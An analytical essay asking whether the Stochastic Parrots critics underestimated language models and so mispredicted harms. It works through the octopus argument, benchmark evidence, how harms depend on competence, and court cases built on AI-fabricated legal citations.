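# Did underestimating language models lead the Stochastic Parrots critics to predict the wrong harms?

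## What the Stochastic Parrots paper said about models and their harms

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) urged their field to stop and think before building ever larger language models. They claimed that these models join word forms together by probability and understand nothing, and coined the name "stochastic parrot" for them ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They also listed harms that would follow from making the models larger and putting them to use.

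Models have since become far more competent than the first kind of claim led many readers to expect. Underestimating models would cast doubt on the paper's predicted harms only if those predictions depended on the underestimate, so the paper's exact wording matters.

### The paper and the dispute at Google

Emily Bender is a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team in autumn 2020, when she, Bender and several colleagues drafted the paper. The published version also lists Angelina McMillan-Major, of the University of Washington, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Gebru's Google colleague Margaret Mitchell.

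On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, the draft had six co-authors, four of them Google researchers. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication, in part because it overlooked recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and that the company cut off her email before she got back. The sequence of events was still unclear when MIT Technology Review wrote about it. By then, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest.

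The paper was famous before most people could read it. Bender's page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, starts with articles from early December 2020, three months before she and her co-authors presented the work at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. A March 2023 headline on that page described the Google debate as having "foreshadowed the future", and in January 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* ran a piece on the phrase "stochastic parrot".

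"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" lists twelve language models from 2019 to 2021, all primitive by today's standards. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of text, and Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion and 745 gigabytes. Researchers mostly used BERT as a component in systems that label or search documents, and it was not built to write text. None of the twelve had been trained on human ratings of whole answers, the later method that turned text predictors into assistants.

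### What models could not do, according to the authors

Throughout the paper, Bender and colleagues made claims of differing strength about what language models can do. In the introduction they wrote that the models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Later they added that a model does not actually understand language even when it tops a benchmark designed to test for understanding. Their most sweeping claim was that generated text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

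If that is right, Stochastic Parrots has to explain why the output reads so well. It argues that coherence is in the eye of the beholder, meaning that the reader supplies the sense of a mind behind the words. When people talk, each keeps track of what the other believes, wants and already knows, and uses this to work out what the words are meant to convey. Readers do the same with books by strangers, and just as automatically with text from a machine.

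The evidence for the claim about benchmarks was partly experimental. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes one case in which BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments. Other researchers then added examples that negated one piece of each original, which balanced out the words that had hinted at the right answer, and BERT's score dropped to chance. In a second case, BERT had been judging whether one sentence follows from another largely by how many words they shared. It did significantly worse than guessing on test items built to defeat that shortcut. In 2020, these findings were a good reason to distrust leaderboards.

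Bender and colleagues set no limit on how well language models could perform. They reported "striking gains", expected models to keep growing as long as greater size improved performance, and acknowledged that GPT-3's text seemed coherent over whole paragraphs. Their claim about form is hard to test because they gave no independent way to tell which tasks can be done with form alone. When a model passes a new exam, a defender can always reply that form was enough for that exam. The claim that models have no model of the world is more open to refutation, since research on their internals could in principle show it to be wrong.

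### The octopus

The theory behind these claims comes from Bender and Koller, who published it a few months before Stochastic Parrots was drafted. Their paper is also the source of the octopus thought experiment, which is often wrongly credited to Stochastic Parrots. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression in some language and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding e means retrieving i from it. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that someone should open or the state of a bank account. Text contains expressions but no intents, so they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn the pairing, however much text it gets.

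In the story that goes with the argument, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer. One day he cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B is getting on with it. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so he repeats something B used to say to similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept that reply, but only because she supplies all of its meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, and when she begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help her.

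In John Searle's older Chinese Room thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following rule books, without understanding a word. Bender and Koller go further than Searle. They argue that a system trained only on form would not only lack understanding but also fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. The weak step is the assumption that memorising is the only way to keep up. A system trained to predict text well might instead learn general rules that apply to messages it has never seen.

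They also limited the argument to systems trained only to predict text. They acknowledged that photographs paired with captions, reading exercises with marked answers, or programs stored with their tests could all supply some of the missing link to the world. Most current chatbots have had training of that sort, so the argument as stated does not cover them, though people still apply it to them.

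### The harms, in the authors' order

Bender and colleagues began with energy and money in their third section. They relied on measurements by Emma Strubell and co-workers, who had put the emissions from one very wasteful training procedure for a translation model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. A single training run of BERT took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Gaining a tenth of a point on the standard score for English–German translation cost about $150,000 in computing. They noted that running a widely used commercial model might eventually take more energy than training it. Their main complaint was that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan suffer the climate effects of English models, while nobody builds comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

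The fourth section, on training data, argues that text from the web over-represents some people at every stage of its collection. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. One common filter removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which excluded many LGBTQ communities' pages along with the pornography. "Stochastic Parrots" predicted that models would absorb the biases that remained and keep outdated attitudes as society changed ("value-lock"), and that their data sets would be too large for anyone to document afterwards.

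"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that the push to beat benchmarks with ever larger models holds back science, because it takes effort away from systems that might capture meaning and from languages with little text. In its sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018, about 26% cited BERT.

The harms that follow from letting people read the output come last, in the sixth section:

1. Models repeat and amplify stereotypes. Readers who belong to the group in question suffer directly, other readers pick up prejudices and act on them, and the text ends up in the training data of later models.
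2. Models produce openly abusive language, with similar and more acute effects.
3. Bias enters systems that classify documents or rank search results, where neither the user nor the person affected can see it.
4. Bad actors order large amounts of plausible text on a chosen topic without caring whether it is true. The examples run from term papers to filling extremist message boards with fake sympathisers, so that potential recruits feel they are among many like-minded people.
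5. Fluent translations hide their own mistakes. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".
6. Users extract personal information that a model has memorised, and larger models leak more of it. Users might also ask for "dangerous knowledge", for which the authors' example is tax avoidance advice. They assumed that such users would know the answers were not credible and would treat them only as clues for a better web search.

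Stochastic Parrots deliberately puts environmental cost first on this list, saying that at the scale of these models "the first consideration should be the environmental cost". It also discusses misuse. The introduction to its sixth section lists the chief dangers as "automation bias, deliberate misuse, and amplification of a hegemonic worldview" (automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked). The paper asks researchers to work through dual-use scenarios and raises the idea of watermarking generated text so that others could detect it. The charge that it ignored misuse is therefore false as stated. A fairer complaint is that nearly all the misuse it considers involves mass-produced text. It gives only one sentence to the possibility that someone might ask a model for dangerous knowledge, on the assumption that the answers are not credible.

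"Stochastic Parrots" did not give probabilities or dates for the harms it listed, or rank them by severity. The closest it came was a remark in the conclusion that applications which believably mimic humans bring "risk of extreme harms". The list therefore can't be scored like a set of forecasts. Readers can check whether a harm happened, and whether it happened by the route the paper described, but a harm that stayed small does not contradict the paper, which never said how large it would be.

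### How far competence outran expectation

The predictions that are easiest to check are in Bender and Koller's appendices. In December 2019 they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This was proved wrong almost immediately by GPT-3, which was released in 2020, was trained only to predict text, and could add small numbers. Their sentence doesn't limit the claim to a narrower kind of training, though a defender might say they had one in mind.

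Whether their other tests have failed too is disputed. GPT-2's advice to the woman with the bear included punching it with a stick and running to the store, and any current chatbot does better. Critics of the test count that as a refutation. Others reply that the octopus had read only two islanders' messages, whereas a chatbot has read survival manuals. Two further thought experiments also restrict what the model learns from. In one, a model learns from Java programs without ever seeing what any program outputs, and then has to run one. In the other, a model sees text and photographs with no connection between them, and then has to count the dogs in a picture. Developers have had no reason to build either model, because ordinary training data contains what these experiments take out. So one prediction has plainly failed and several remain more or less untested on their own terms, though those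 terms have turned out to matter little to what models can do in practice.

Benchmark scores support the same conclusion. Bender and Koller had praised DROP, a benchmark whose questions require simple arithmetic on the contents of a paragraph, as a more stringent test of understanding. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 80.9 out of 100 on it, according to figures collected in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026). It also solved 92% of a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from 2025, scored 81.4% on a competition paper for strong secondary-school students. Zimmerman and colleagues treat such scores with caution because small changes to the wording of a problem can lower them. Bender had made a similar point about BERT.

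In their own experiment, they tried to avoid this by making the correct answer look wrong. If a model only continues familiar patterns, it should do badly when instructions call for text unlike anything in its training data. They described invented languages to four models, one of them in two modes, without giving examples of correct output, and collected 50 answers per model for each set of rules.

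The first set used letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts listed the pairs and asked for an ordinary English story, while others presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical answer, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the English story and 57% in the new-language story. Seeing the pairs in the prompt can't explain this difference, because both kinds of prompt included them. In the second set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb. When the instructions emphasized that the two verbs must be unrelated in meaning, the verb pairs became less similar in every model.

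In the hardest set, the models had to translate from one invented language into another, under about fifteen rules at once. An ending that marked the past tense in one language marked the future in the other, so copying endings across would give the wrong tense. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did. They lost most of this ability on a second translation task, which used mostly digits and punctuation and had a correct answer that shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 in its step-by-step reasoning mode, 0.06 for the next best model, and zero for two models. Qwen3 in that mode sometimes produced the key exactly.

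That last result is hard to reconcile with the picture of a system "haphazardly stitching together" sequences it has seen before. But the study is weaker evidence against the 2021 paper than its title suggests. Zimmerman and colleagues say they are testing a "strong" version of the parrot idea, in which surface statistics explain everything, and not the original wording. The verb result is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument, since they had granted that a model can learn from text alone which words are similar. Only one of the four models, Llama 3, was a plain text predictor of the kind that the original argument covers. It gave the weakest results, with nothing detectable on the digit task and no reliable difference between the two kinds of story prompt. The work is also a preprint covering half of a planned analysis, and a copying error left one story condition with two wordings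 instead of three. A search of eight training collections found no trace of the rules, but nobody outside the companies can check what the commercial models were trained on. None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the scores understate what the technology could do by then.

All of this evidence is about competence, meaning how reliably a system completes tasks. Competence can be measured, if imperfectly, and the low expectations for it in 2020 were wrong. Understanding, meaning a link between words and something outside language, is a separate question. Zimmerman and colleagues claim no finding about human-like understanding, and Gebru and Bender were still writing against AI hype in September 2026.

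A passage on machine translation in Bender and Koller suggests why test scores will not settle whether language models understand. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, with no matched sentences. Bender and Koller admitted that if these systems ever became as accurate as those that learn from matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their thesis. But they concluded that such a result would mean accurate translation does not require understanding. By that reasoning, no score can be evidence against their claim about understanding, but the claim also cannot be used to predict which tasks a model will fail at. Readers who took it as a limit on performance were adding something to it, with some encouragement from phrases like "any pure LM".

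## When a harm prediction depends on a capability claim

The claim that language models understand nothing does not by itself predict any harm. Predicting a false arrest or a leaked home address also requires premises about what models can do without understanding, what people will use them for, and who checks the results. Only some of the predictions in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" depend on a capability premise, meaning a premise about what models can or cannot do, so the models' later success can't count against every prediction in the paper.

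### The dependence test

We can test whether a prediction depends on a capability claim by writing the prediction out as an argument, removing the claim, and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the remaining premises.

The prediction about personal information doesn't depend on a claim about how capable language models are. A model stores parts of its training text, that text contains people's private details, and a determined user can prompt the model until it reveals some of them. Bender and colleagues made the same point when they wrote that the risk "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence of synthetic text".

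The Stochastic Parrots remark about dangerous knowledge is different, because it treats a model's answers as "synthetic and therefore not credible", useful only as clues for a search. This depends on a capability premise, that nobody can trust an answer if a model produced it. Without that premise, a user with good reason to believe the answer can skip the search, and the harm is much greater than the one the paper described. So the test can show that a prediction holds, fails, or was too small. An underestimate is easy to overlook because the predicted harm did happen.

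Whether a mistake about capability undermines a harm prediction depends on which claim was wrong. A prediction about errors requires only that models are often wrong, not that they understand nothing. Many of the harms in the 2021 paper also require a model that writes well enough for readers to take its text as meaningful, so a critic who thought GPT-3 was useless would have had no reason to predict them.

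### Three kinds of harm

Sorting the 2021 list by what a model must be able to do gives three groups.

Some harms can occur even if a model isn't competent. A model that writes gibberish still uses electricity and can leak text it has memorised. Stereotypes picked up from training text can skew a system that sorts job applications, even if that system generates no text. Competence still affects the size of these harms, because companies build data centres for products that people want.

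Other harms require output that is believable but wrong enough to hurt someone. Machine translation is the clearest case in the paper. Bender and colleagues pointed out that readers judge more fluent translations to be more accurate, and that long coherent passages could remove the clues that used to alert people to mistakes. This kind of harm arises when text sounds more accurate than it is, so the danger is greatest when a system's output is neither incoherent nor perfectly accurate.

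The remaining harms depend on the model doing a task well, such as writing an essay that earns a student a pass, changing a stranger's mind, or producing attack code that runs. Extremist recruitment only partly depends on this. Filling a message board with fake sympathisers, the use Bender and colleagues described, takes nothing more than plausible text in bulk, but persuading a doubtful reader in a private conversation takes skill.

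Underestimating models affects the case for each group of harms differently. It barely changes the argument for harms that need no competence, though it may lead someone to expect too little of that harm. It makes harms that depend on competence look remote or impossible. The effect on predictions of fluent error is less obvious, and some arithmetic helps clarify it.

### More errors from better models

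The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people rely on 1 million answers a year from a model that is wrong 30% of the time. They act on 300,000 errors a year. A few years later, people rely on 1 billion answers a year from a better model that is wrong only 2% of the time. They now act on 20 million errors a year, about 67 times as many, even though each answer is fifteen times less likely to be wrong.

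The number of harmful errors is N × e, where N is the number of answers people rely on and e is the share that are wrong. This number rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. In the example, errors would have increased if people had relied on more than 15 million answers.

People tend to rely more on a model that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. As a result, more errors can go uncaught when a model improves, even if it gives the same number of answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and its users check nine in ten. If checking catches every error, about 30 get through. Its successor gives 1,000 answers with only 50 wrong, but users check just one in ten, so about 45 get through.

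The example shows that someone could correctly predict a great deal of harm from false answers while badly underestimating how accurate the models would become. It doesn't show that the better model is worse overall, since 980 million of its billion answers are correct. A person deciding whether to use the model should care about its error rate rather than the total number of errors. The total matters to whoever has to deal with the mistakes, such as a court or a hospital, but it doesn't measure severity, because it counts a wrong recipe and a wrong drug dose equally.

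### Small gains on long tasks

Misuse works differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful task takes ten steps and that all of them have to succeed. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and success at one step is independent of success at the others, the chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself ten times, or p¹⁰. At 80% reliability per step that is 11%. At 98% it is 82%. Longer tasks are even more sensitive:

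| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing ten steps | Chance of finishing fifty steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The assumption that steps fail independently is rarely true. If failures come in clusters, because one misreading of the task spoils several steps at once, the chance of a clean run is higher than the table shows. Attackers can also try again, unless they get only one attempt. Someone who can tell when a step has failed and repeat it once raises the reliability of each step from 80% to 96%, and the chance of finishing ten steps from 11% to 66%. Someone who can't spot the failed step but can run the whole task twenty times has about a 90% chance of at least one success.

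Someone who ranked the dangers of language models on the assumption that reliability would stay near 80% would still include energy use and leaked data. They would also include false answers, but rank them too low, because they would expect few people to rely on such a model for long. They would leave out the fifty-step attack, since a 1 in 70,000 chance of success makes it not worth attempting. The harms on their list would be real, and work on them would not be wasted, but the list would omit the harms that grow fastest as models improve.

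### The garden path

The 2021 paper also predicted a harm to research, and of all its claims, this one would be weakened the most if its capability premise were wrong. Bender and colleagues asked whether language models' success on tests of understanding had led their field "down the garden path". They argued that researchers were putting a great deal of effort into beating these tests, but that the models beat them by manipulating form, so the scores brought nobody closer to a machine that understands language. Meanwhile, they said, researchers were neglecting methods that capture meaning and methods that need only small, carefully chosen data sets, which could be built for more of the world's languages.

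The charge of misdirection depends on the premise that success on these tests is a trick with linguistic form. Research is misdirected only if it doesn't lead to what people want from it. Large language models turned out to be the right approach for anyone who wanted software that could summarise a report or answer questions about it, and no rival method has come close. No rival has had comparable funding either, which a defender could cite as a sign that the field chose the wrong method, but this isn't much evidence because we would expect the same funding gap if language models had won on merit.

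The defender could instead keep Bender and Koller's definition of understanding, under which the field may still have missed its goal. But then the harm is only that the field neglected a scientific aim most users of the technology don't share. "Stochastic Parrots" also posed this as a question and said only that it was "far from clear" that the effort was helping, so it did not flatly predict that large models would disappoint.

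Two parts of the argument still hold. One is a criticism of earlier language models by the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, which Bender and colleagues revived. She held that researchers who use such models have three options. They can treat the task as recovering a message from a noisy signal, which rarely makes sense outside speech recognition. They can assume a statistical relationship between inputs, outputs and meanings that they know to be invalid. Or they can give up on theoretical insight and treat the models as "just some convenient technology". Companies have done very well with that technology, but it doesn't follow that linguists have learned much about language from it, even when models score better. Research on what models learn internally might teach them more, and Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that such research raised interesting questions.

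The other surviving part concerns languages with little written text. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that over 90% of the world's languages, used by more than a billion people, had little or no support from language technology. Only 7% of GPT-3's training data was in languages other than English. A method that needs terabytes of text can't directly serve a language that doesn't have that much, whether or not the resulting model understands anything. The better the method works for English, the further behind the other languages fall. Bender was still arguing in a January 2022 talk that large data sets push "low-resource" languages to the margins.

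This part of the argument also depends on a claim about capability, in this case that what a model learns from English helps little with a language like Dhivehi. Stochastic Parrots reported mixed evidence. One study tested mBERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages, on four languages with little data. It did better on some basic grammatical tasks than models trained on a comparable amount of text in a single language. But a survey covering 29 tasks found that single-language models generally beat mBERT when their builders had adapted the design or found more text. If learning carries over well from large languages to small ones, large models narrow the gap that the critics feared they would widen. Researchers have to measure this for each language, because a theory of meaning can't settle it. As an alternative to large models, the critics praised Masakhane, a project in which African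 researchers and speakers build translation systems together without amassing terabytes of data. It would be worth supporting even if large models worked well.

### Whether "stochastic parrot" is a description or a prediction

Bender replied to critics in May 2026 that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. She also said that the harms she and her co-authors had called foreseeable had occurred.

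These two statements are compatible. But if "stochastic parrot" only describes how a system works and implies nothing about how well it performs, then no test score can refute it, and it can't have helped to predict any harm that depends on performance. The predictions must have come from the paper's other premises, such as biased training data or the human habit of finding meaning in text, so their success is evidence for those premises and not for the phrase.

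"Stochastic Parrots" at least once treats whether language models understand as something experiments can test, rather than only a matter of description. In the section on the garden path, Bender and colleagues wrote that no understanding takes place in language models, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data". If an experiment can show that models lack understanding, a different result from the same experiment would have been evidence that they have it.

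Bender's public remarks since then have varied in strength. In a November 2024 lecture, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers any question with a random stock phrase. She added that giving a model reliable documents to work from would not fix this. "By chance" could mean that nothing in the system is directed at truth, so a correct answer is an accident. On that reading, the remark is again a description. But a Magic 8 Ball is no more likely to be right than wrong, so comparing a model to one is a claim about performance. That claim was false by 2024, since GPT-4 had already solved most of a set of school mathematics problems whose answers nobody could get by luck. The student newspaper may have left out context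 that softened the remark.

In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that good answers only test how closely a system models its training data, and that anyone who claims a system understands must not hide the data that could verify the claim. That demand is reasonable because outsiders can't inspect most companies' training sets. Bubeck also thought that benchmarks don't show understanding, although he drew the opposite conclusion about the models. But Bender also said that in education, healthcare and the law, synthetic text is "worse than nothing", and supporting that claim requires comparing outcomes. For a patient with no doctor, whether a chatbot is worse than nothing depends on how often it is wrong, how serious its errors are and what the patient would have done without it. The answer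 could differ between tasks and between models.

Bender's more recent statements are often more careful. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) wrote that a system wouldn't be intelligent even if it flawlessly performed a task we associate with intelligence, which clearly separates competence from understanding. But a few lines later they made a forecast about competence, writing that human-sounding language over-sells a system that is "likely to under-deliver". In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender said that companies are selling something that clearly can't work the way they say it does, which could be true of even a very capable product if the advertising promised more. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that a model doesn't always give true or useful information, which hardly anyone would dispute. She made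 a much bolder capability claim in the same interview when she dismissed both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts as fiction about all-powerful machines, although a machine doesn't have to be all-powerful to do serious damage.

Other defenders have given up the performance claims altogether. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer who respects the 2021 paper, went through its definition line by line and revised it to describe systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability. He grants that a chatbot connected to a live timetable is more useful because it can tell you whether your train has left, but he doesn't think the connection changes much about meaning. He found it hardest to accept that the text is not grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind", because companies now adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, which in effect tunes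 the text to an imagined reader.

Salvaggio's version is consistent, and it implies nothing about what a model will fail to do. Critics object that the old name, "stochastic parrot", still misleads people. According to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the term was coined for models that had only learned to predict the next piece of text, and those are nothing like today's systems. That overstates the difference, because today's systems still learn to predict text as one stage of training. But the original definition includes the word "haphazardly", which poorly describes a system that training has pushed towards correct answers.

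*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 forum post, splits the phrase into separate claims and judges each one separately. It rejects the claim that models don't genuinely update their beliefs, treats the claim that they have no real goals as weakened but not refuted, and calls the claim that they have no accountability or social role "unkillable". These verdicts are one critic's opinion, but the last is important for the harm predictions. Bender and colleagues wrote that the risks of synthetic text are "deeply connected" to the fact that it can enter a conversation without any person or organisation answering for it. This premise is about institutions, since a company could accept responsibility for its model without changing the model. It also passes the dependence test, because if a chatbot slanders someone, it matters who is responsible, however capable the chatbot is.

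### Systems that do not work

The best case for paying attention to incompetence comes from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) and doesn't involve meaning. In it, Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that many AI products don't work and that these failures are a major source of harm. From a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the product was said to use AI or data and its failure had caused the reported harm. They sorted the causes into four groups: impossible tasks, bad engineering, problems that appear after release, and false or exaggerated claims by sellers.

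A Michigan system wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. In Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams and labelled 97% of the tests suspicious, after which the government began cancelling students' visas. In the one case that involved a language model, someone searched Google for what to do during a seizure, and the system listed things not to do because it couldn't handle the negation in its source.

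Raji and colleagues criticised other critics as well as companies. They borrowed the word "criti-hype" for criticism by people who take a seller's claims at face value and then worry about how powerful the product must be. They said that people who fear misuse often assume the system is highly competent, and that people who fear losing control of AI assume the industry can get a system to carry out any clearly stated objective. They called the fear of losing control "extremely premature".

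They were right that those harms come from competence and require systems that work. But the 283 cases can't show that failure causes more harm than misuse does, because the researchers chose cases in which something had failed. Most also involved narrow tools for scoring or identifying people rather than general language models. And "premature" is a judgement about 2022 that has to be reconsidered whenever the technology changes, whereas the claim that many products on sale don't work can stay true for decades.

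Some of the critics' premises about what AI can't do are much more durable, because the limits come from the task and the data, and a better model won't remove them. No improvement in AI will let a system read a person's criminality from a photograph of their face, because the face doesn't contain that information. Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes happen, which don't exist because police find more crime where they look for it. But a better model could disprove claims that models can't do arithmetic or follow a long set of instructions.

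Raji and colleagues also show how people in the field read the 2021 paper at the time. Their 2022 paper, presented at the conference where Bender and her co-authors had presented theirs, cites the 2021 paper for the practical limitations of language models and for the fragility of models when the context changes slightly. Fellow critics were therefore using it as a source on how well models perform, so this reading wasn't just a mistake by hostile outsiders.

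It is also hard to divide systems into those that work and those that don't, because how reliable a system has to be depends on who is using it. The same model can be too unreliable for its intended customers but good enough for a criminal. A hospital can't accept a tool that gives the wrong dose one time in twenty, whereas a fraudster who sends 10,000 messages can accept 9,900 failures, because each one costs almost nothing.

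### Dangerous competence without understanding

The inference from "it understands nothing" to "it can't do anything dangerous" depends on the premise that dangerous tasks require understanding. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) doesn't contain that premise, and it warns of many dangers from systems that it says understand nothing. The theory behind the paper also gives the inference little support. Bender and Koller were prepared to say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, and anyone who accepts that has to allow the same for writing attack code or planning a fraud.

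The paper's account of coherence supports the same conclusion. If readers supply the meaning of a model's text, they can also act on that meaning. A chemist who follows correct instructions gets the same result whether or not the source of the text understood what a flask is. With an agent, a language model connected to tools, no reader is needed, since a valid command to delete a file deletes it. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio wrote that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for such systems, while still defending the 2021 paper as a whole.

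Lack of understanding could even make a competent system more dangerous, if the system can carry out a plan without grasping what the plan will do to people. So a critic who believes that models understand nothing could be among those most worried about their growing abilities. To offer reassurance instead, the critic would have to name tasks that require understanding and show that models keep failing at them. Bender and Koller tried this with simple addition, which GPT-3 could do within a year.

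## Fabricated facts in courts, newsrooms and offices

Bender and colleagues predicted that readers would trust a language model's sentences as if a person or organisation were accountable for them. The public record of this misplaced trust in fluent text is unusually good, because judges write down what went wrong.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of a Palestinian man who was arrested in 2017 after machine translation turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Anyone who couldn't read the original Arabic saw only a clear, grammatical threat, with no sign that the software had made a mistake. The man had not used the translation or asked for it.

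Bender and colleagues were less exact about which kinds of errors to expect. Their section on harms covers distorted translations and bad actors who don't care whether a text is true, but it has no example of an honest user who asks a question and gets an invented source. They reprinted an answer in which GPT-3 gave the leader of the Wagner mercenary group a detailed career, including a seat in the Russian parliament, but they used it to show how coherent the text seemed and did not discuss whether the career was real.

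### A brief citing cases that did not exist

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim brought in New York against the airline Avianca and described in Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for opposing the request, because their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with made-up quotations and internal citations.

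When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also generated these copies, which contained more false citations. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

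The original mistake fits the prediction closely. A legal citation looks like something a court and a publisher stand behind, and automation bias explains why the lawyers trusted it and filed the brief. It doesn't excuse their defence of the brief after others raised the problem, which Castel found was in bad faith and punished along with the error.

In a blog post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had naively assumed the publicity would deter other professionals from making the same mistake.

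### More than two thousand decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, listed 2,184 decisions in his database on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. These figures are from Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded and analysed the list. The total on 17 May was 1,455, so he added about five decisions a day over the summer, though some may have been older rulings he had only just learned of.

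Charlotin lists a decision if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged and never confirmed. Readers can send him cases, and he doesn't claim the list is complete. It includes warnings, so 2,184 is not the number of people courts have punished. Among the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction.

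The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. Separate counts in Canada and Britain also rose. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports a Canadian tally of 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's count, which includes suspected cases, rose from 76 on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

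According to Droit-inc, Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, observed in August 2026 that people without lawyers were filing better-written documents with more fictitious references, and that courts now have to check references one by one. Her observation supports Bender and colleagues' account. Judges used to be able to treat bad writing as a sign that a document needed care, and that sign has become less useful.

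Clients can also lose cases because of these mistakes. The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, in which a New York federal court ended the case by ruling against one side because its lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings. When the court ordered him to explain earlier false citations, he included fabricated ones in his reply.

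### Officials who relied on a draft

Government lawyers and judges have made the same mistake. A federal district court temporarily blocked Mississippi's law restricting teaching about diversity in public schools. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the court's order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, named the wrong parties, quoted invented passages of the law and relied on declarations from fictitious people. The court admitted that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, but called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected its core reasoning.

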